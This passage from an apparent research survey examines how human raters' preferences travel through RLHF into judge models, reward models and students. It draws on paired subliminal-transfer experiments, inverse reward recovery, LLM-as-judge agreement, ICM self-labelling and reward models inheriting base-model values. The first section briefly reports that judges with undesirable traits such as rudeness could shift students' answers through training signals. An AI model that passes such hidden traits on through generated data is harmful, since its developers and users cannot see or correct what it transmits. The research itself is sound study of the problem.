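Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs. Both runs started with the same student and prompts, but the judges had different preferences. For example, one might love elephants and the other tigers. Comparing the two trained students cancelled out any change they shared, such as learning the required format. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, animals, type of list and way of giving the judge its preference. They excluded two because of problems with the lists, and established that the preference transferred in 17 of the other 46.

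These effects were tiny. In a typical case, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired students. In several cases, the animal the student named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, because such a judge's preference favoured different lists. They did find that judges with a preference for undesirable traits, such as rudeness, could affect a student's answers. They used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so we can't infer from the finding about full fine-tuning whether their effect also depends on LoRA.

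Ordinary transfer doesn't require a matching system prompt or shared ancestry. If a teacher hedges an answer, the hedge is in the words that the student learns to reproduce. GPT-4o and Gemini passed on their styles to Mistral and Qwen students from unrelated families, and another model could remove much of the effect by rewriting the text. The Zephyr paper likewise describes finding and deleting GPT-3.5-turbo's phrase about lacking personal experiences. Human preferences about tone, length and caution can pass through visible text in nearly every pipeline, and probably pass that way far more than through hidden signals.

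### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a trained model and works backwards to the reward that shaped it. The implicit-reward formula makes this possible in principle for someone who has the model's probabilities from before and after preference training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Insights from the Inverse* using only what the models wrote.

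To create a case with a known reward, the researchers trained a reward model on comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They used it to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then treated the reward as unknown. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the same model before this training. They fitted a new reward model to score the non-toxic output higher, with a penalty that counted wrong orderings twice as heavily.

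The recovered reward classified labelled text correctly 84.15% of the time for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The paper's abstract reports "up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences", which doesn't match the larger model's figure. Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to train new models. On toxicity tests, these did as well as or better than models trained with the original reward, so by that measure the reward had been transferred from one model to another through text alone.

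The "preferences" here are labels on single comments, not comparisons between two answers to the same request. Toxicity is also easy to identify because a few offensive words often reveal it, whereas a rater's preference for humility or detail depends on the whole answer. An 88% score on toxicity therefore doesn't mean that anyone could recover 88% of what InstructGPT's contractors liked.

The pairs have a further problem. The researchers put only non-toxic outputs on one side and only toxic ones on the other, so the new reward model might have learned to recognise toxicity from the sorting even if the first round of training had changed nothing. The recovered reward also matched the labels slightly better than the original reward had, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from the sorting or from Pythia's pretraining. A useful control would be to sort outputs from the untrained model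 alone and test a reward model fitted to them.

A small demonstration in the same paper partly does this. Joselowitz and colleagues trained a Pythia model to complete sentences such as "The neighbour is ..." with polite adjectives instead of insults. When they used both toxic and non-toxic examples, the recovered reward had a precision of about 75%, meaning that three-quarters of the completions it classed as non-toxic really were. Without toxic examples, precision was still 64%, on data where half the completions were non-toxic. The trained model's ordinary outputs therefore revealed something about its reward, but adding toxic examples revealed a good deal more.

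### Isolating the raters' part

Most of these experiments show preferences passing from one model to another, but few isolate the preferences that came from human raters. GPT-4o and Gemini differ in their pretraining text, demonstrations and size as well as in their raters, so any of these differences could explain why a student resembles one of them. The subliminal experiments control the source of the preference, but that source is an instruction to love wolves or elephants, not human ratings. Joselowitz and colleagues come closest to isolating the raters' influence, because they had the same model before and after training on a reward built from labelled data.

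A cleaner test would borrow the paired design that Kim and Choi used. A researcher would take one demonstration-trained model and make two teachers from it. One would train on a set of human comparisons, and the other on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. Each would then teach a student, with the same prompts and the same base model. Let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be how often the two teachers hedge on questions like the one about the cannonball, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be how often their students do. The share of the raters' influence that gets through is

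$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{t_1 - t_0}$$

Suppose a teacher trained on human comparisons hedges 88% of the time and a teacher trained without them hedges 50% of the time, while their students hedge 70% and 45% of the time. The comparisons raised the first teacher's hedging by 38 points and its student's by 25, so about two-thirds of the effect passed on. The second student's 45% came from pretraining or demonstrations and would have been there without the comparisons. Someone who saw only the first student might attribute all 70% to the raters.

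The same design would work for a judge or a reward model. Researchers could use open base models and public sets of human comparisons, such as Anthropic's. They would need a laboratory's private information only to study the raters behind a closed model such as GPT-4.

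## Judges without preference training, and how well they agree with people

A student model can learn a judge's preferences, but the judge may have learned them from pretraining text rather than from human raters. If a base model would make nearly the same choices as the judge, RLHF added little to the judge's preferences, and little of what the student learns from the judge comes from human comparisons.

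Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and proposed using models such as GPT-4 in place of human evaluators. They wrote that because these models are often trained with RLHF, "they already exhibit strong human alignment".

To measure the alignment, they had six models answer 80 two-part questions. They collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the answers too. These are the results for the first part of each question:

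| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear verdicts only | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 was evidently a good substitute for these voters. But the comparison can't show that RLHF was the reason, because the other judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude, had also been trained with it.

### Three reasons a judge might agree

A judge may match raters because it learned from their labels, because it learned similar standards from human text, or because one answer is plainly better. Almost any judge that understands the cannonball question will prefer the hedged answer, A, to GPT-3's reply that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, wherever it learned its standards. The choice between A and the blunt answer, B, depends more on taste, though a preference for hedging could still come from labels or pretraining text.

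Easy pairs can account for a lot of agreement. Let $e$ be the share of pairs with a plainly better answer, which everyone picks, and let $c$ be the judge's agreement with people on the rest. Overall agreement is

$$e + (1-e)\,c$$

If 70% of pairs are easy, a judge that agrees with people on all of those and guesses at random on the rest will agree with people 85% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' test included easy pairs, because one of the six models was the base model LLaMA-13B, whose answers seldom won. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

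GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which doesn't require unusual insight. If 90% of people would pick the same answer in each pair, two people chosen at random would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a judge that always picked the popular answer would agree with a random person 90% of the time. Some of the human votes were also close decisions. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the people found those reasons reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

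RLHF was not enough to make a good judge. When two similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%. When an answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have had better preference data than the other two, but it was also a more capable model.

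### A judge that had no reinforcement learning

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with labels from Google's PaLM 2 models, which had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. This rules out RLHF in the strict sense, but human ratings could still have been used to select the instruction data. OpenAI, for example, trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, but on samples that raters had given top marks. Such selection seems less likely for PaLM 2, because the paper cites an instruction-tuning method from 2021, before InstructGPT. An auditor would still need to see PaLM 2's instruction data before entering "none found".

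The researchers used pairs of answers that people had already compared: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. PaLM 2 judged each pair in both orders, as SALMON's judge did. The researchers trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's, then trained a small PaLM 2 student with each reward model and had people rank the students' answers.

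| Comparison | Wins on summaries | Wins on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against no reinforcement learning | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against no reinforcement learning | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and judged 88% harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback, and 64% before either. If PaLM 2's labels were only a noisy copy of the human ones, we would expect the model trained on them to do worse than the model trained on human labels.

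Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no separate reward model. PaLM 2 rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability PaLM 2 gave it. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint the student started from, but people still preferred the trained student's answers to that checkpoint's 66% of the time.

Both kinds of feedback made the students' answers longer. PaLM 2's labels did so without a length bonus like SALMON's, so a judge can apparently lengthen a student's answers even if the judge itself wasn't trained with RLHF. Both students still beat the original after the researchers adjusted for length.

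These results are strong evidence that a judge model that hasn't been through RLHF can do a rater's job. They don't show that PaLM 2 and the raters had the same preferences, because people can like two student models equally for different reasons.

### Preferences before and after alignment

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, estimated how much various qualities of an answer influenced the choices of people and of 32 language models. Models of similar size had similar preferences regardless of their training methods, and alignment tuning did not significantly change the preferences of pretrained models.

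This is direct evidence for the pretraining explanation, although a broad comparison could miss a change in one narrow preference, such as a liking for hedged answers. The study also found that people clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits. A judge that learned from InstructGPT's contractors to favour hedged answers could therefore disagree with ordinary users, so measured agreement with people depends on which people the researchers asked.

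Models can also have different priorities when they judge and when they write. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh et al. (2024) ranked factors such as length, fluency and number of facts by their influence on people's choices. They ranked the factors in the same way for eight models, first as judges and then as writers. For the writing test, each model wrote answers meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5.

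The best correlation with the human ranking was 0.822 when models judged answers but only 0.289 when they wrote them. The models consistently made their high-scoring answers longer, even on tasks where people cared more about other things. RLHF rewards a model for what it writes, so if it were the main source of a judge's standards, we might expect the model's writing to match people's priorities at least as well as its judging does. The results are only suggestive evidence that RLHF isn't the main source, because writing a deliberately mediocre answer is an odd task that reveals little about how a model normally writes.

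### A base model that labels its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, started from pretrained models with no post-training, including Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset and then trains the model on those labels.

For preference data, each item contains a prompt, two answers and the claim that one answer is more helpful and harmless than the other. The model labels the claim true or false. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It scores a labelled dataset $D$ as

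$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled items}) - I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label on item $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. With four items, the sum is −0.42 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, and −2.77 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. Labels that follow one recognisable idea of helpfulness therefore score better than haphazard ones. Labelling every claim true would also be predictable, but it would make A better than B and B better than A, which counts as a contradiction.

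The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. The method picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with early mistakes, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on pairs of answers to Alpaca prompts. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 2,000 pairs, with labels from three sources. They then compared its choices on 933 other pairs with the majority view of four people.

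| Source of training labels | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| One person per pair | 65.5% |
| The base model, through ICM | 68.0% |

The base model's own labels worked slightly better than labels from people or from a preference-trained judge. This may be partly because a single annotator's choices are noisier than the majority vote in the test. The base model may also have found its own labels easier to learn from. In a separate check, Wen and colleagues made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models did worse with them.

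GPT-4o's labels and the human labels gave nearly the same result. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in GPT-4o's post-training may limit its judgment of helpfulness. That would be consistent with secondhand feedback, but one pair of similar scores is weak evidence for it.

Without ICM, the base model did no better than chance when asked directly which answer was better, even with a carefully written prompt. Commercial chat models also did worse than ICM when asked directly. Preference training therefore still has an important role even if a base model already has the relevant knowledge, because training could make the model apply one standard consistently. Other methods can do this too, as ICM did here without human labels.

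Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. Nothing in ordinary writing about poetry suggests this rule, so a model could learn it only from labels or instructions. The same should hold for any preference peculiar to one group of raters. If OpenAI's contractors rewarded more hedging than most readers would want, a base model probably wouldn't have learned that from general text.

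### Where human labels made a difference

In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet's base version on 5,000 pairs. One used ICM labels and another used human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The ICM version averaged 0.79 on RewardBench. The human-labelled version did better, especially on two hard test sets, where it reached 0.66 while most of the reward models were close to chance. With a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than human labels.

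The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the two Sonnet reward models. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants' answers about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

The human labels helped most where taste should matter least, which is surprising if we think of human comparisons mainly as a record of taste. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's labels were more accurate on these tasks. The grader was another model, and Anthropic probably used human comparisons to train it. If so, any shared preferences should have favoured the human-supervised assistant, which makes the other assistant's chat score more impressive.

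*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on moral questions. The researchers used ICM to label 4,000 examples, then trained a reward model based on Mistral on those labels. That model labelled the rest of the data for training a final reward model, which was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of moral judgments, close to the result with human supervision.

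Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, show how much human labels can improve a judge that learned very little in pretraining. Their judge was OPT-125M, a 2022 model with about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3. They split 100,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons into two parts and trained the judge with DPO on the first, which contained between about 6,000 and 50,000 comparisons depending on the run. The judge then labelled the second part, with the human choices removed.

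Tao and Li chose between two answers using the judge's implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between the probability it gives an answer after DPO and the probability it gave before. Larger students trained on the judge's labels did as well as or better than students trained on human labels for the same pairs. Judges based on OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained in the same way, gave similar results. In some cases, OPT-125M did better than GPT-4, which was only prompted.

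The judge had learned from thousands of human comparisons in the same collection as the pairs it labelled, so the phrase "weak LLM feedback" could wrongly suggest that the method avoids human feedback. The pipeline's audit entry is "direct", although the human choices reached the student only through the judge. Llama-3-8B was not a much better judge than the far smaller OPT-125M, which suggests that pretraining was not the main source of the judge's ability. These particular labels may be too noisy to show a better judge's advantage, though.

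In the evaluation, a separate reward model scored most of the answers, and GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and found the two kinds of student about equal. When OPT-125M disagreed with the human label, the answer it chose was better nearly half the time. Tao and Li see this as a sign that the human labels are unreliable. Pooling thousands of labels may also have helped the small judge match the judges it was meant to replace.

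### What reward models keep from their base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of base model influences which values a reward model favours. Preference labels therefore don't determine everything a reward model rewards, and the base model affects more than how well it learns them.

One study examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then compared the rankings of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends". Psychologists call these values agency and communion.

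The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate. On average, the Gemma models' ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In an earlier study of two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "Love".

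To look for the source, Christian and colleagues compared the base models directly. The log-ratio between two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward, but it can be enormous for a nonsense token that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama, respectively. If $p$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.6, the score is 0.44. If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in a million, the log-ratio is larger, but the weighted score is only about 0.000003.

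In a comparison of small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. Some of this split between agency and communion existed before post-training, since word probabilities in the pretrained versions also showed it. Meta's and Google's preference training could have caused the rest.

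Next, the researchers trained new reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. With the second version of Skywork-Reward's collection, which has about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to make the gap small. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen kept a distinct balance of values even with that much data.

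Another two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

The experiments show that preference data can change a reward model's values without fully replacing the ones it started with. A student trained with such a reward model could therefore learn preferences that neither its own developers nor any raters chose. The experiments used mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how often a leaning towards "Freedom" would change which of two full replies the reward model scores higher.

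### Assistants' answers in pretraining text

All this evidence rests on the assumption that a base model has had no preference training, which was fairly safe until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people have posted large numbers of assistants' answers online, and developers have collected some of them along with other web text.

In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining and that all the text in that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

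Such pages are an early form of the teacher route. If a base model was trained on thousands of questions followed by ChatGPT's replies, many of them hedged, it may favor the hedged cannonball answer because it resembles those replies. A researcher who uses the model as a judge will see a base model with no RLHF, but its preference may still come partly from OpenAI's raters.

Wen and colleagues argue that the Llama models were unlikely to have been trained on the test data, because the untrained models scored close to chance. They also state that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text did not include the data they used to train the assistants. Neither point shows whether the models had been trained on other assistants' answers, which is a different kind of contamination.

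The problem affects some experiments much more than others:

| Experiment | Judge or starting model | Likely exposure to assistants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic's pretrained model, 2022 | Very little |
| SALMON | Llama 2, pretraining text up to September 2022 | Very little |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2, released in May 2023 | Possible, probably limited |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2024 and 2025 | Likely |
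| Christian and colleagues | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, released in 2024 | Likely |

"Very little" is safer than "none" because OpenAI was already selling InstructGPT models in 2022. OPT-125M also predates ChatGPT, but it was used as a judge only after being trained on human comparisons.

The cleanest tests therefore used older and mostly weaker models. Constitutional AI's pretrained labellers improved with size, which suggests that general ability explains part of the later models' success. SALMON's self-labelling did reasonably well on helpfulness but poorly on Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet produced more impressive results, but they were more capable and had probably also been trained on far more text written by AI assistants. The experiments can't separate these two advantages.

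### Separating the two explanations

Pretraining seems to better explain agreement about ordinary helpfulness. Lee and colleagues found that students trained with a judge that had no reinforcement learning were as popular as those trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues used no human labels and still matched people slightly better than GPT-4o's labels did. Raters' labels better explain preferences that an outsider wouldn't guess, as the sun poems illustrate. They can also correct a base model where it is weak, as Anthropic's labels apparently did in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' 85% agreement fits either explanation, since it combines easy pairs, widely shared standards and any special tastes of GPT-4's raters.

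A matched test would use one base model and two groups of raters who label the same pairs. One group would be told to reward humility, as OpenAI's contractors were, and the other to reward direct answers. The researcher would train one judge on each group's labels and a third on labels from ICM. The third judge needs this training because a base model that can't follow the task would seem to have no preferences.

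New pairs would then show where each judge's choices came from. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Judge's training labels | Agreement when both groups choose the same answer | Agreement with the humility group when the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| From the humility group | 82% | 80% |
| From the directness group | 82% | 25% |
| From the base model, through ICM | 78% | 55% |

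On pairs where the groups choose the same answer, the judge with no human labels scores 28 points above chance, and human labels add only four more. Where the groups differ, changing the labels moves the result by 55 points. A single agreement score over all the pairs would not show this difference.

To measure the effect of assistants' answers in pretraining text, the researcher would repeat the test with two base models of the same size. They would train on equal amounts of text, one entirely from before ChatGPT's release and the other with some of that text replaced by assistants' answers. If the ICM-trained judge scored 78% with those answers and 70% without them, eight of its 28 points above chance would depend on text from earlier assistants. Some of those eight points could still reflect useful facts in the answers. Replacing the assistants' answers with answers to the same questions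 from a model without preference training would show how much came from earlier raters.
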